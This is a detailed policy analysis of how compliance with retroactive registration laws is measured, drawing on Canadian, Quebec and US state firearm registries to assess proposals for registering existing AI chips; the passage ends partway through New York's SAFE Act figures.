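# Compliance with laws that require owners to register goods they already have: firearms, drones and AI chips

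## What a retroactive registration mandate is and how compliance is measured

A retroactive registration mandate is a law that requires owners to register items they acquired before the duty existed. Most experience with such laws comes from firearms. Canada imposed one on rifles and shotguns in the 1990s. New York and Connecticut did so in 2013 for "assault weapons", a legal category of mostly semi-automatic guns that each state's statute defines differently. New Zealand began a firearms register some years after its 2019 ban on most semi-automatics. The United States applied a mandate to hobby drones in 2015. Some researchers now want governments to do the same for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. How many owners would register chips they had already bought?

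*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, urges states to identify stockpiles of AI chips on their own territory and abroad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers chips with hardware for verifying how their owners use them. Even if every new data-centre chip had that hardware, a large installed base (the items owners already have when a rule takes effect) would lack it. The paper proposes registering these older chips, starting with a "census" based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. It forecasts that the computing power left unaccounted for could then shrink to the scale of marginal sources such as consumer chips. This forecast implies high compliance, and past mandates are one way to test it.

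### Neighbouring policies

Registration at the point of sale puts the duty on a business. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes this for state-of-the-art chips, with a unique ID for each chip and a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. According to the paper, these companies are fully capable of tracking and reporting the transfers, which is plausible. A retroactive mandate covers items people already have, so the state gets a record only if the owner comes forward or if third-party records (ownership information from sellers, importers or insurers) identify the owner. The proposed chip census would depend on third-party records.

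The *Glossary, Definitions and Help* of GunPolicy.org, an online library of gun-law data, uses "registration" for a record of the object as it moves between owners and "licensing" for a judgement on whether the owner is qualified. Police can have a complete list of licensed gun owners without having a list of their guns.

Surrender orders and buybacks, in which the state pays owners to hand items in, end possession, while registration usually lets owners keep their items. Legislators often combine the two approaches. They may grandfather existing owners, which means banning sales but letting those owners keep what they have, often on condition that they register it. They may also declare an amnesty, a fixed period in which owners can register or surrender an item without prosecution. Surrendered guns need to be counted separately from registered ones, because an owner who hands in a rifle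 has obeyed the law but has nothing left to register.

### The compliance rate

The compliance rate is

c = R / N

where R is the number of items registered and N, the denominator, is the number that the law required owners to register. R comes from the registry. N is nearly always an estimate.

Suppose owners register 50,000 rifles under a new law. If the law covers 60,000 rifles, the compliance rate is 83%. If it covers 100,000, the rate is 50%, and if it covers 400,000, the rate is 12.5%. The number registered, R, is the same in all three cases and shows only that the number covered, N, is at least 50,000 (leaving aside people who register things they did not have to). If an estimate of N is four times too high, the calculated compliance rate will be a quarter of its true value.

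The mandates in Canada, New York, Connecticut and New Zealand were followed by public arguments over N, the number of guns that should have been registered. *N.Y. Data Reveals Futility of Gun Registration Laws* (2015), published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, calculated a 4% compliance rate for New York by dividing 44,485 registered guns by an estimated one million. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP asks why compliance with gun licensing was so difficult to estimate.

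R can also be ambiguous, though less often. California required owners of certain rifles to register them by the middle of 2018. The Washington Free Beacon published state figures that the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group, had obtained through freedom of information requests. By the end of June the state had approved 12,519 guns and rejected 1,373 registration attempts, and 52,443 applications were still pending. Counting only approvals gives an R of 12,519, while including pending applications gives about 65,000, five times as many. An owner who applied on time has arguably complied with the law, so a rate based on approvals partly measures how fast the state processed applications.

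### Estimating the denominator

Small Arms Survey's *Estimating Civilian Owned Firearms* (2011) recommends using as many methods as possible, because each has its own weakness. Registration data can be the most reliable indicator of gun ownership where registration is mandatory and owners accept it. Measuring compliance with a new mandate, however, requires a separate estimate of total ownership, because registrations are only the numerator of the compliance rate.

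**Household surveys** usually undercount guns. Cook and Ludwig (1997), in *Guns in America*, analysed a 1994 telephone survey of 2,568 American adults and estimated that there were 192 million privately owned guns. In households headed by married couples, women were much less likely than men to report a gun in the home, so most of the estimates rely only on people who owned guns themselves. Some people skip the question, as 11.8% of 10,400 participants did in *Nonresponse to an item assessing firearm ownership*. They were younger and less often male than the declared owners, so they may not all have been hidden owners. Others answer falsely. In a small home-safety study, *Evaluation of a mobile safety center's impact on pediatric home safety knowledge*, several participants denied having a gun at home and then reported using the gun lock that the researchers had given them. If owners conceal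 guns from interviewers, N comes out too small and compliance looks too high, and these owners are probably also the least inclined to register their guns.

For rare items, surveys can instead overestimate ownership. Cook and Ludwig explain why in discussing how often people use guns in self-defence. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, only one respondent in every thousand can wrongly answer no, while 999 can wrongly answer yes, so two mistaken yes answers are enough to inflate the estimate. The same problem applies to surveys about a law on an uncommon type of gun, and respondents may also be unsure whether the law's definition covers their rifle.

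Survey estimates are noisier when they rest on few respondents. Fletcher, Azrael and Miller (2026), in *Privately made firearm in the US*, estimated how many guns Americans had assembled from kits, printed or machined themselves. Almost 13,000 people completed the survey, but only 138 of them owned such a gun. The paper multiplies 2.9 million owners by an average of 3.5 guns to reach 10.1 million. Including one respondent who reported owning 100 raises the total to 12.8 million. The confidence interval on the average is 1.8 to 5.2 guns, and that uncertainty alone would put the total anywhere between about 5 and 15 million.

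**Production, import and sales records** can be used to estimate N without surveying owners. Humphreys and Wiebe (2024), in *Disposing of Unwanted Firearms and Firearm Injury Prevention*, added up the guns manufactured for the American market since 1946, subtracted exports, and assumed that 1% of the stock is lost each year to damage, decay or destruction. They estimated that there were 378 million guns in 2022. The assumed loss rate matters a good deal, since their forecast for 2034 is 565 million guns at 1% and 450 million at 3%. Assuming too few losses therefore tends to overstate N and understate compliance. The records also miss goods that never passed through a recorded sale, including most home-made guns. They give poor estimates for a single state or province, because owners take their guns with them when they move.

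Even careful national estimates can differ widely. Berrigan, Azrael and Miller (2022), in *The Number and Type of Private Firearms in the United States*, used a household survey to estimate the American total at 326 million in 2019. Humphreys and Wiebe cite an estimate of over 393 million from Karp (2018), in *Estimating Global Civilian-Held Firearms Numbers*. The gap is about a fifth of the lower figure, even though researchers have studied American gun ownership intensively. Estimates for one legal subcategory in one state are likely to be much more uncertain.

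**Background-check counts** record attempts to buy guns, not the number of guns owned. *Prevalence of Firearm Ownership Among Individuals With Major Depressive Symptoms*, which used the FBI's figures to validate a survey, notes that they do not show how many different people bought guns and that some purchases require no check. Cook and Ludwig estimated that only about 60% of acquisitions in 1993 and 1994 went through federally licensed dealers. Estimates of N based on check counts are too low to the extent that they miss acquisitions without a check, and too high to the extent that they include resales, which add no guns to the stock. Roughly a third of the handguns and 40% of the long guns that people acquired in those years were second-hand. The FBI's categories (handgun, long gun, multiple purchase) are also too broad to identify assault weapons. Check counts are better for detecting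 a buying rush before a ban than for estimating how many guns people already own.

**Industry and expert guesses** are often the only figures available, and the press relies on them heavily. The Trace (2015), a news site that covers gun violence, reported industry analysts' estimates for Connecticut that it took from a newspaper columnist. The Small Arms Survey found that in both Switzerland and Yemen, expert estimates of gun ownership differed by a factor of ten. High estimates make a mandate look futile, which helps its opponents, while low ones help the officials who run it.

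Even a rough estimate of how many people own a covered item can be a better denominator than a count of everyone who might own one. In Illinois, the people who registered before the January 2024 deadline made up 1.22% of those with a state firearm owner's card, according to the Lincoln Daily News, but most cardholders presumably own nothing that the law covers. Dan Eldridge of a gun dealers' association thought that other estimates of the number of owners might put compliance between 4% and 8%, which implies that between 15% and 30% of cardholders own a covered gun. WBEZ (2024), Chicago's public radio station, used a national poll in which 20% of gun owners reported having an AR-15, the best-selling rifle of the type. Applying that share to cardholders gives a compliance rate of about 6%.

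**Police encounters** can be used to estimate compliance without knowing N. If officers check every covered gun they come across and find that a fraction u is unregistered, then 1 − u estimates the compliance rate and R / (1 − u) estimates N. With 50,000 registrations and 60% of the guns unregistered, compliance would be 40% and N would be 125,000. But officers mostly come across guns through crime, and criminals are probably less likely to register, so the method tends to understate compliance among ordinary owners. Where police use the register to decide whom to inspect, they will find a disproportionate number of registered guns, and the method will overstate compliance instead. The sample is also small. Fletcher and colleagues cite 27,490 privately made guns recovered at crime scenes in 2023, or about 0.3% of the estimated stock of such guns.

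### Counting owners or counting items

Owner-level compliance is the share of owners who registered at least one item, and item-level compliance is the share of items registered. For example, if 90 owners have one item each and 10 owners have 20 each, there are 100 owners and 290 items. If only the 90 register, owner-level compliance is 90% and item-level compliance is 31%. If only the 10 register, and they register all their items, the figures are 10% and 69%.

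American gun ownership is concentrated enough that the difference between counting owners and counting guns matters. Berrigan and colleagues found that the half of American gun owners with more than two guns held 87% of all guns. In *The Stock and Flow of U.S. Firearms* (2017), which reports a 2015 survey, the 8% of owners with ten or more guns held 39%. A register could therefore include most owners and still miss most guns if collectors didn't register. A collector who registered only two of ten rifles would also count as compliant under an owner-level measure.

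For AI chips, the item-level rate is more informative than the owner-level rate, because a government would want to track computing power. *The Closing Window* contrasts a few easily trackable hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres) with many small owners, and warns that continued sales to small owners would make it much harder to consolidate the chips later. If only the hyperscalers registered, owner-level compliance might be very low while item-level compliance was high.

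### Lawful exits and ageing records

Owners can comply with a mandate without registering. Before the deadline they can sell the item outside the jurisdiction, export it, destroy it, or modify it so that it no longer meets the legal definition, for example by replacing the parts of a rifle that make it an assault weapon. Each of these options reduces N. Suppose that 100,000 rifles were in the state when the law passed, and that owners lawfully disposed of or altered 20,000 and registered 50,000. The registered rifles are 50% of the original stock and 62.5% of the 80,000 that still needed registering. If an analyst also counts the rifles that were lawfully disposed of or altered, the compliance rate is 70% of the original stock.

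All three figures are defensible measures of different things, but the last two need a count of exits, which usually nobody has. An owner who changes a rifle's stock so that the law no longer covers it has no reason to tell the police, so officials can't distinguish that owner from one who hid an unaltered rifle. Rates that ignore exits are therefore biased downwards, by an amount that depends on how easy the law makes it to leave. A definition based on a few detachable features probably produces many exits, while a definition that covers every firearm leaves only sale, export and destruction as ways out.

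The compliance rate on deadline day is also a poor guide to how accurate the register will be ten years later, because keeping it current requires a report at every sale, move or loss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chip registry in which owners report what they hold and where, and each sale requires an update with the new owner and location. It rates the feasibility of such a registry as high, within less than a year. Even if one is set up that quickly, resellers may not keep filing updates.

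Registers become less accurate over time. The Small Arms Survey notes that where registration lapses without automatic renewal, weapons disappear from public records while their owners still have them. Entries can also remain after an owner scraps or exports a gun without telling anyone, which makes R too high. How quickly records go out of date depends on how often items change hands. Guns change hands slowly: Cook and Ludwig found that the average gun in circulation in 1994 had been with its owner since 1981. For an item that changes hands faster, if compliance were 80% at the deadline and a tenth of the accurate entries went out of date each year without being updated, the register would have the right owner for 47% of the original items after five years.

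## Canada's long-gun registry, 1995 to 2012, and Quebec's successor

Canada has required owners to register handguns since 1934, but it did not require them to register ordinary rifles and shotguns ("long guns") until the late 1990s. The Firearms Act, which became law on 5 December 1995, extended registration to every firearm, including millions of long guns that people already had. Because the law covered every firearm, owners could not avoid registration by changing a few parts of a rifle.

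### Licences, deadlines and amnesties

Owners needed a personal licence, which officials issued after a background check, and then a registration certificate for each gun. Nobody could register a gun without a licence or a valid permit from the older system, according to *Fall 2001 Estimate of Firearms in Canada*, a report that the polling firm GPC Research wrote for the government. Owners had until 1 January 2001 to get the licence and until 1 January 2003 to register their guns.

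Because licensing came first, officials had the names and addresses of about two million owners before the registration deadline. But owners could drop out at either step. If 90% of owners get a licence and 80% of those register their guns, only 72% comply with both requirements. The incentives also differed, since hunters needed a licence to buy ammunition, but an owner who never sold a gun had little practical reason to register it.

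When the registration deadline passed, the Canada Firearms Centre, the agency then in charge, still accepted registrations only on paper. A grace period ran until 30 June 2003. The government abolished the fees for registering and transferring guns in May 2004, too late to explain how many people registered by the deadline.

A first offence of possessing an unregistered long gun was a summary offence, the less serious class of crime in Canada, but repeat offenders could get up to five years in prison under the Criminal Code. Most owners of long guns faced little risk after May 2006, when a new Conservative government declared an amnesty. The RCMP, the federal police force, took over the programme that month, and its *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) describes the amnesty as a way to give certain owners time to comply without fear of prosecution. The government kept extending the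 amnesty, and in June 2006 it introduced a bill to abolish long-gun registration. An owner who had not yet registered could reasonably decide to wait.

### How many guns owners registered

The register held 5,893,447 firearms by 4 January 2003, according to the Justice Minister's answer to a parliamentary question, available on openparliament.ca. The minister also reported that 74% of licensed owners had acted to comply with registration.

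That 74% is a share of owners, not guns, and it excludes owners who never got a licence. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006), a follow-up audit, cites the Centre's own estimate that almost 90% of all owners had complied with licensing. Multiplying the two rates gives about 67% of all owners. This may still be too high, since the 74% presumably counts owners who had registered only some of their guns as having "acted to comply".

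About 1.6 million rifles and shotguns, one in five, were still unregistered when the grace period ended, according to NRA-ILA's summary of a Globe and Mail report. The register kept growing afterwards. The totals for 2006 and 2010 below come from National Post's *RCMP's Canadian Firearms Program* (2012), and the 2009 total is the sum of the RCMP's counts for the three classes of firearm.

| Date | Registered firearms, all classes |
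|---|---|
| 4 January 2003 | 5,893,447 |
| 2006 | 7,102,466 |
| 31 March 2009 | 7,360,981 |
| 2010 | 7,646,699 |

These totals include handguns and other restricted or prohibited firearms. In March 2009 the register held 6,690,792 "non-restricted" firearms, the class that covers ordinary long guns. The later totals also include guns that people bought new after the deadline and registered at the time of sale. Those registrations are not evidence of compliance by existing owners. Dividing the 2010 total by the lower of GPC Research's two estimates of the 2001 stock gives a "compliance rate" above 100%.

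New guns can be roughly separated from late registrations using the register's later growth, which was about 136,000 guns a year between 2006 and 2010. If new guns were added at the same pace from 2003 to 2006, they made up about 540,000 of the 1.2 million increase in those years, and the remaining 660,000 or so were older guns that their owners registered late. That would bring the number of existing guns on the register to about 6.6 million. The estimate is crude because some of the growth after 2006 was also late registration, and some guns left the register when they were scrapped or exported.

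Ownership also became more concentrated. The number of licensed owners fell from 1,908,011 to 1,848,000 between 2006 and 2010, while the average number of registered guns per owner rose from 3.72 to 4.14. The total number of registered guns could therefore rise even as the number of licensed owners fell.

### The quarrel over the number of guns

The government commissioned GPC Research to estimate, before the deadline, how many guns owners had to register. In autumn 2001 the firm contacted 21,650 people and interviewed 3,011 gun owners, who reported an average of 3.22 guns each. It multiplied this average by 2.46 million, its estimate of the number of owners from a survey of 6,145 households a year earlier. The result was 7.92 million guns, including 4.16 million rifles, 3.22 million shotguns and 0.49 million handguns.

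A few respondents had a large effect on this total. One reported 302 rifles and another reported 201 shotguns. Removing three collectors from the sample lowers the estimate by 460,000 guns, to 7.46 million. The number of owners is also uncertain. The 2000 survey found an average of 1.23 owners per gun-owning household, and the 2001 survey found 1.14. Using the newer figure with the same two million households gives about 7.3 million guns.

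The Justice Minister told Parliament, in another answer on openparliament.ca, that the survey had a margin of error of ±2.06%. That margin applies to percentages in a sample of this size, such as the share of owners who have a rifle. The margin for the total number of guns is much wider. For shotguns alone, GPC Research estimated an average of 1.31 per owner, ±0.24, which amounts to plus or minus almost 600,000 shotguns.

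These margins don't allow for owners who hid their guns from interviewers, and there are signs that some did. GPC Research estimated that Canadians had 490,000 handguns, yet by March 2009 owners had registered 670,189 restricted and prohibited firearms, which are mostly handguns. Some of the difference is rifles in those classes and guns bought after 2001. But if owners had understated their long guns by the same proportion, there would have been about 10 million rather than 7.4 million. Owners may well be more secretive about handguns, so 10 million is probably too high.

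The share of households that reported owning a gun also fell as the law tightened. In a survey of 10,103 households for the Department of Justice in the early 1990s, Angus Reid Group found that 23% reported owning one. GPC Research found 17% in 2000, shortly before the licensing deadline. Some owners had presumably sold or surrendered their guns, and gun ownership may have been declining anyway. But telephone surveys are unreliable here, because owners may not admit to having guns when the government has just made it a crime to own them without a licence.

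Other official figures were vaguer. Department of Justice Canada's *Firearms, Accidental Deaths, Suicides and Violent Crime* put the total at seven million or more, including as many as 1.2 million handguns. Statistics Canada told Parliament, in an answer on openparliament.ca, that its trade and manufacturing data could not support a reliable estimate. Its only ownership survey, in 1976, had found more than five million guns, but the agency thought the true number that year could have been from six to ten million.

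Critics of the registry argued for higher estimates of gun ownership. Gary Mauser, a professor emeritus at Simon Fraser University who has written widely against Canadian gun laws, has estimated that 3 to 3.5 million Canadians own guns. If they owned 3.22 each on average, the total would be between 9.7 and 11.3 million. Vic Toews, who was public safety minister when the government repealed the registry, says in a transcript on openparliament.ca that the previous government kept reducing its estimate of the number of long guns so that compliance would appear to rise. He illustrated this with a starting figure of 14 million.

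Toews was right that a lower N gives a higher rate. The official estimates above do not show the steady reduction he described, since the government's figure went from "at least seven million" to 7.9 million. However, if owners became more secretive with interviewers as the deadlines approached, the surveys could have lowered N and so raised the rate without any official manipulating N.

The table applies each estimate to the 4 January 2003 count and to the roughly 6.6 million existing guns that owners eventually registered.

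| Source of N | N (millions) | Rate at 4 January 2003 | Eventual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPC Research, without three collectors | 7.46 | 79% | 88% |
| GPC Research, main estimate | 7.92 | 74% | 83% |
| Statistics Canada, top of its 1976 range | 10 | 59% | 66% |
| Mauser's number of owners, 3.22 guns each | 9.7 to 11.3 | 52% to 61% | 59% to 68% |
| Toews's example | 14 | 42% | 47% |

Mauser has also made a much more pessimistic claim about registration in general: that roughly a sixth of guns end up on registers, based on evidence from several countries. The claim appears in a footnote in *Hubris in the North* (Mauser 2007), quoted in TheGunMag, a magazine of the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. It cannot be true of Canada. If the 5.9 million guns registered there were a sixth of the total, Canadians would have owned 35 million, more than one per person and about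 ten for each of Mauser's 3.5 million owners.

Police seizures provide a check that does not depend on surveys. The RCMP searched the register for guns that police forces had seized since November 2008 and found that owners had registered 46.5% of the non-restricted ones. If seized guns were typical, the 6.69 million registered long guns would imply a total of 14.4 million, almost exactly Toews's figure. But seized guns are unlikely to be typical. Police sometimes used the register to find guns to seize, which would raise the percentage, but many of the guns came from people who were probably less likely than other owners to register, so 46.5% is more likely to be too low than too high.

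Homicide guns are an even worse sample. In *Affidavit*, a sworn statement against Canada's 2020 ban on many semi-automatic rifles, Mauser cites Statistics Canada data showing that 201 of 2,290 homicide guns (9%) were registered. He takes this as evidence of widespread refusal to register. But most gun homicides in his figures involved handguns, many crime guns are smuggled, and the 2,290 is close to the total number of gun homicides, so it probably includes cases where the police never found the weapon. By the same method as before, a registered share of 9% would imply more than 70 million guns in Canada.

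The final share of guns registered was plausibly between 60% and 85%. The upper figure assumes that owners answered the government's survey honestly. The lower figure requires a total of about 11 million guns, which is possible but rests mainly on assumptions about people who did not answer honestly.

### Accuracy, cost and use by police

Before the deadline, the government raised the number of registrations partly by relaxing the standard for describing a gun, a change also meant to reduce the burden on owners. Owners did not have to give the model or exact barrel length, and nobody inspected the gun. The Centre planned to correct the records whenever a gun changed hands. By October 2004 it had verified 27% of registered firearms.

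After 24 October 2004, almost 142,000 guns changed owners and were verified for the first time, which revealed errors in the register. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 12% of the certificates needed a correction to the make, 9% to the action (for example from bolt action to semi-automatic) and 3% to the serial number. Only 0.1% needed a change of legal class, which determines the kind of licence the owner must have. William Baker, a senior official of the programme, emphasised the 0.1% figure in evidence to a parliamentary committee (published on openparliament.ca) and blamed the other errors on the flood of applications around the deadline. Whether the errors matter depends on what the register is for. A wrong make rarely affects whether someone may own the gun, but a wrong serial number can prevent police from tracing it.

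The RCMP's evaluators found that in the early years officials had entered some guns more than once under different serial numbers, which inflated the count. They also reported that officials had corrected many errors over time, and that the error rate had fallen from 2% to 1%.

The Act also required owners to re-register about 1.2 million handguns and other restricted or prohibited weapons that were already in an older federal register. By the 2006 audit, owners had re-registered only about half, a surprisingly low share given that the state already had an owner's name for each gun. Part of the reason is that many of the old records were outdated or wrong, as a 1994 study for the Department of Justice had found. Some of the other 600,000 guns had presumably left the country or been scrapped long before, but nobody could say how many.

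The new system had similar problems. Between July and October 2005 the Centre revoked 2,653 registration certificates because the owners' licences had expired, and it did not know what had happened to 62% of the guns. It could write to the local police, but they had no duty to reply. Of the notices it sent to owners about revoked registrations, 23% came back as undeliverable.

The auditors also criticised the Centre for withholding its compliance figures. It had published the estimate of almost 90% licensing compliance in its 2003–04 report but dropped it from the next one because the underlying information was becoming outdated. The auditors thought it should either give Parliament a figure or explain why it could not. After that, the government had no official estimate as current as its count.

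The programme's cost did more political damage than its errors. The Fraser Institute (2001), a free-market think tank, recalled a promise that registration would cost no more than $85 million over five years. Mauser and Kopel (2002), in *Disaster Up North*, gave the promised net cost as $2 million. The actual net cost to March 2005, including licensing as well as registration, was $946 million, or about $130 for each gun on the register in 2006. Computer systems accounted for a large part of this. Developers began the second version of the main database before its legislation and regulations were in place, and auditors expected it to cost at least $90 million.

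By the end, however, registering long guns was cheap. A 2009 consultant's study, cited by the RCMP's evaluators, estimated that dropping long guns from the registry would save between $1.2 million and $3.65 million in the first year. The government would still have had to run the licensing system and the handgun register, and it could not recover what it had spent building them.

Evidence that the register was useful to police is mixed. Daily queries rose from 1,811 in 2003 to 9,806 in 2009, but much of the growth probably came from automatic queries, because several police forces had set their computers to search the firearms database whenever an officer ran any check on the national police system. Of the 2009 daily queries, 6,722 were searches by name and only 271 were searches by serial number, the kind that identifies a particular gun.

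Police had better evidence from specific cases. In one, a man had reportedly pointed a rifle at a co-worker and threatened to kill him. The register listed nine long guns in the suspect's name, and officers recovered all nine with a warrant. Specialist units that traced guns and investigated smuggling told the evaluators they could not do without the register, and 81% of trained users surveyed agreed that its results had helped in major operations. Ordinary patrol officers were more sceptical. Some said they always assumed there was a gun in the house, and others did not trust the register because they knew it was incomplete.

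That scepticism is reasonable, because even at 85% compliance an officer can't assume that an address with no registered guns has none. When the registry does list guns, officers know what to look for, which is why it worked better for enforcing court orders than for predicting danger. The RCMP concluded that the registry should continue so that compliance could rise. But its evaluators were assessing their own organisation's programme, and much of their evidence came from interviews with people who ran or used it.

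### Provincial resistance and repeal

Alberta challenged the Firearms Act in court with the support of five other provinces and the territories, arguing that the federal government was regulating property, a provincial matter. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act as criminal law. But provincial governments run most criminal prosecutions, and several, including Alberta and Saskatchewan, announced that they would not prosecute people merely for failing to register a long gun. Federal prosecutors could still bring charges under the Act, but police in those provinces had little reason to spend time on such cases.

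In July 2003 a judge granted Inuit in Nunavut a temporary injunction against the registry until the courts decided whether it violated their treaty rights to hunt without a licence or fee. Including their guns in the total that should have been registered would therefore exaggerate non-compliance. Elsewhere, Aboriginal interviewees told the RCMP's evaluators that only a small number of people in their communities took part. They cited treaty rights, remoteness, language and the cost of services that they felt should be free.

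The annual amnesties probably did more harm than the provinces' refusals, because they applied across the country and came from the government responsible for the registry. Many of the people the RCMP's evaluators interviewed believed the amnesties had removed the duty to register, although the law had not changed. The evaluators wrote that repeated amnesties were "eroding the credibility of the regulatory system". Quebec's public security minister made the same complaint to the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security (2010). Nobody measured how many fewer guns people registered because of the amnesties.

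Several repeal bills failed before a Conservative majority in Parliament passed Bill C-19 in 2012. The law ended the duty to register non-restricted long guns and ordered officials to destroy the records. Licensing and handgun registration continued. Quebec sued to obtain its residents' records and lost in the Supreme Court in 2015 by five votes to four, after which the federal government destroyed those records too. When the federal government banned many rifle models in 2020, it therefore had no list of who owned the previously non-restricted ones.

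### Quebec's own register

Quebec had to start again, and its legislature passed a Firearms Registration Act in 2016. The act took effect on 29 January 2018 and gave owners of long guns one year to register them. Registration was free, and owners could do it online.

Quebec's register held fewer than 285,000 guns shortly before the deadline, less than 18% of the more than 1.6 million predicted, according to America's 1st Freedom's *Oh Canada, How's That Gun Registration Working Out?* (2019). The magazine belongs to the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun registers. It published the figure on 10 January 2019, 19 days before the deadline. Compliance by the deadline must have been higher, since many people wait until the last moment, as Canadian owners had in 2002.

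A late rush is unlikely to have closed the gap with the federal registry, though. To reach 74% of 1.6 million, Quebec would have needed another 900,000 registrations in those 19 days, or about 47,000 a day. An inflated prediction would not fully explain the gap either. For 285,000 guns to be 74% of the total, Quebecers would have had to own only 385,000, but GPC Research had estimated that they owned 1.89 million in 2001. Even allowing for owners who had since died, moved or sold their guns, registration was much slower than under the federal law.

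Quebec had several advantages that should have made compliance higher there. Registering had become easier and cheaper since 2002, when owners had to fill in paper forms and the federal government still charged fees. Quebec's political leaders also supported registration more strongly than Ottawa's had, since the province's legislature had voted unanimously three times to keep the federal registry.

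The time owners had to register may better explain the difference in compliance. Under the federal Act, they had seven years from its passage, and the licensing campaign reached many of them first. RCMP employees remembered booths in small-town shopping malls, staffed by summer students, when the programme began. Quebec allowed one year and no longer had the federal list of who owned which long guns. Its penalties were also milder, because a province can't make criminal law. Quebec relied on fines, whereas the federal Act had made owning an unregistered gun a crime.

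Owners had also learned from the first registry. Those who registered in 2002 had filled in the forms and in some cases paid a fee, and the government then suspended enforcement, abolished the duty and deleted the data. Those who ignored the law had mostly suffered no consequences. Guy Morin, a Quebec gun-rights activist quoted in America's 1st Freedom, presented the low count as deliberate defiance of an absurd law. Some owners were surely defiant, but the count before a deadline would also be low if owners were unaware of the law or slow to register.

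A comparison between people who had complied with the federal law and people who bought their first gun after 2012 would help to separate these explanations. If experience of the first registry was the cause, the earlier registrants should have been more reluctant to register than new owners in similar circumstances. Official records can no longer be used to make that comparison, because the federal government destroyed the list of registrants.

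## Assault-weapon registration in New York and Connecticut, 2013 to 2014

Canada's registry covered every rifle and shotgun, but American states have mostly required owners to register existing guns only if they are assault weapons. This makes the number of guns subject to registration harder to estimate, because an analyst has to work out how many guns people own and how many of those meet a technical definition. New York and Connecticut both imposed this requirement in 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Both states banned further sales of assault weapons but let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them. Critics put compliance at about 4% in New York. Estimates for Connecticut run from 13% to 44%, depending on how many guns the law is assumed to cover.

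### Earlier registrations in California, New Jersey and Connecticut

California became the first state to ban assault weapons in 1989, after a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton. The law covered about 60 types of gun, and people who already owned one had until 31 December 1990 to register it. The state's Department of Justice and the National Rifle Association both estimated that Californians owned about 300,000 of these guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Longer Arms Registration Asked* gave a range of 200,000 to 300,000.

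The number of guns registered was harder to pin down because it changed so quickly. About a month before the deadline, owners had registered only 5,150 guns, or 1.7% of 300,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gun Owners Ignoring Law on Registration*. An NRA official predicted massive civil disobedience. Newspapers then publicised the low count and the penalties, and more than 2,000 applications a week began to arrive, according to the paper's *Assault Gun Registration Rush Is On*. By February 1991 the department had about 8,000 registrations completed by the deadline and another 19,000 that owners had mailed by then, together 9% of the 300,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Favors More Time for Assault Guns* (1991).

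Later accounts often relied on lower registration counts. *Disarming Approach*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, used 18,000 (6%), and The Trace was still using about 7,000 (2%) in 2015. The late rush to register suggests that many of the owners who had not registered were slow or uninformed, but about nine guns in ten were still unregistered afterward.

Under California's initial policy for late applicants, the state Department of Justice would return their forms and fees, warn them that they now possessed an illegal gun, and give their names to local police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lungren Will Face Early Test on Late Gun Registration Policy*. Gun owners called this a trap because someone who had ignored the law altogether was safer than someone who applied on 2 January. A new attorney general, Dan Lungren, asked the legislature for more time, and the state Senate voted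 30 to 3 for a 90-day amnesty. The registration period for these guns closed on 31 March 1992, according to the California Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

New Jersey's 1990 law let owners register only guns that the state had approved for target shooting, and only if they belonged to a rifle or pistol club. Everyone else had a year to sell the gun to a dealer or out of state, make it inoperable, or hand it to the police. After that, possession carried up to five years in prison. The state attorney general's *Annual Report Concerning Assault Firearms* (Del Tufo, 1993) gives totals of 987 guns registered, 920 made inoperable and 26 surrendered. The Los Angeles Times' *Toughest Ban on Assault Rifles in U.S. Takes Effect in N.J. Today* gave an estimate of 300,000 owners. If each owned one gun, the state could account for only 0.6% of the total.

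That percentage is a poor measure of compliance, because owners did not have to report sales. Del Tufo called selling "arguably the most attractive" option and said there was no way to count the guns that had left. The state still had no count in 1998, when the New Jersey Department of Law and Public Safety's *Attorney General's Report Concerning Assault Firearms 1997* (1998) listed 921 guns made inoperable and 40 surrendered. N is also doubtful, because the estimate for New Jersey was as large as the one for California, which had almost four times as many people. The two laws defined the guns differently, but at least one of the estimates was probably far too high or too low.

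Connecticut had run an earlier registration. People who had lawfully owned an assault weapon before October 1993 had to apply for a "certificate of possession" by 1 July 1994, according to a letter in the Connecticut *Attorney General's Opinion* (1994). The statute now gives the deadline as 1 October 1994, according to Giffords, a gun-control organisation. The certificate records the gun's description and identifying marks and the owner's name, address, date of birth and thumbprint. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *Summary of State Gun Laws* (2020) treats the certificate as effectively a form of registration. Connecticut used the same certificate in 2013.

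### New York's count and the 4% figure

New York's SAFE Act, enacted in January 2013, required owners to register rifles, pistols and shotguns that had a detachable magazine and at least one item from a list of "military" features, such as a folding stock, a flash suppressor or a bayonet lug. Registration was free, and owners had until 15 April 2014. They could avoid registering by selling the gun out of state or removing the listed features. Under New York's Penal Law, an owner who knowingly failed to register committed a misdemeanour. An owner who did not know about the requirement got a warning and 30 days to register or surrender the gun.

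The New York State Police refused to publish totals, arguing that the SAFE Act's confidentiality rule, which protects the names of registered owners, also covered statistics. They received 2,019 requests for such records between January and September 2014, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Court Orders SAFE Act Records Released in Lawsuit Against Cuomo*. The gun-rights group SCOPE and a radio host, Bill Robinson, went to court to get the figures. In April 2015 Judge Thomas McNamara ruled that the exemption did not apply, according to Newsday's *Judge orders Cuomo administration to release gun data*. The police released the figures that June, more than a year after the registration deadline, showing that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns, or about 1.9 each.

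The 4% rate is based on an estimate of one million from the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association. According to NRA-ILA's *Are the Wheels Coming Off in Connecticut?* (2014), the NSSF used the same approach for New York as for Connecticut, drawing on surveys, consumer purchases, background checks and private sales. The NSSF described its method too generally for anyone to repeat the calculation.

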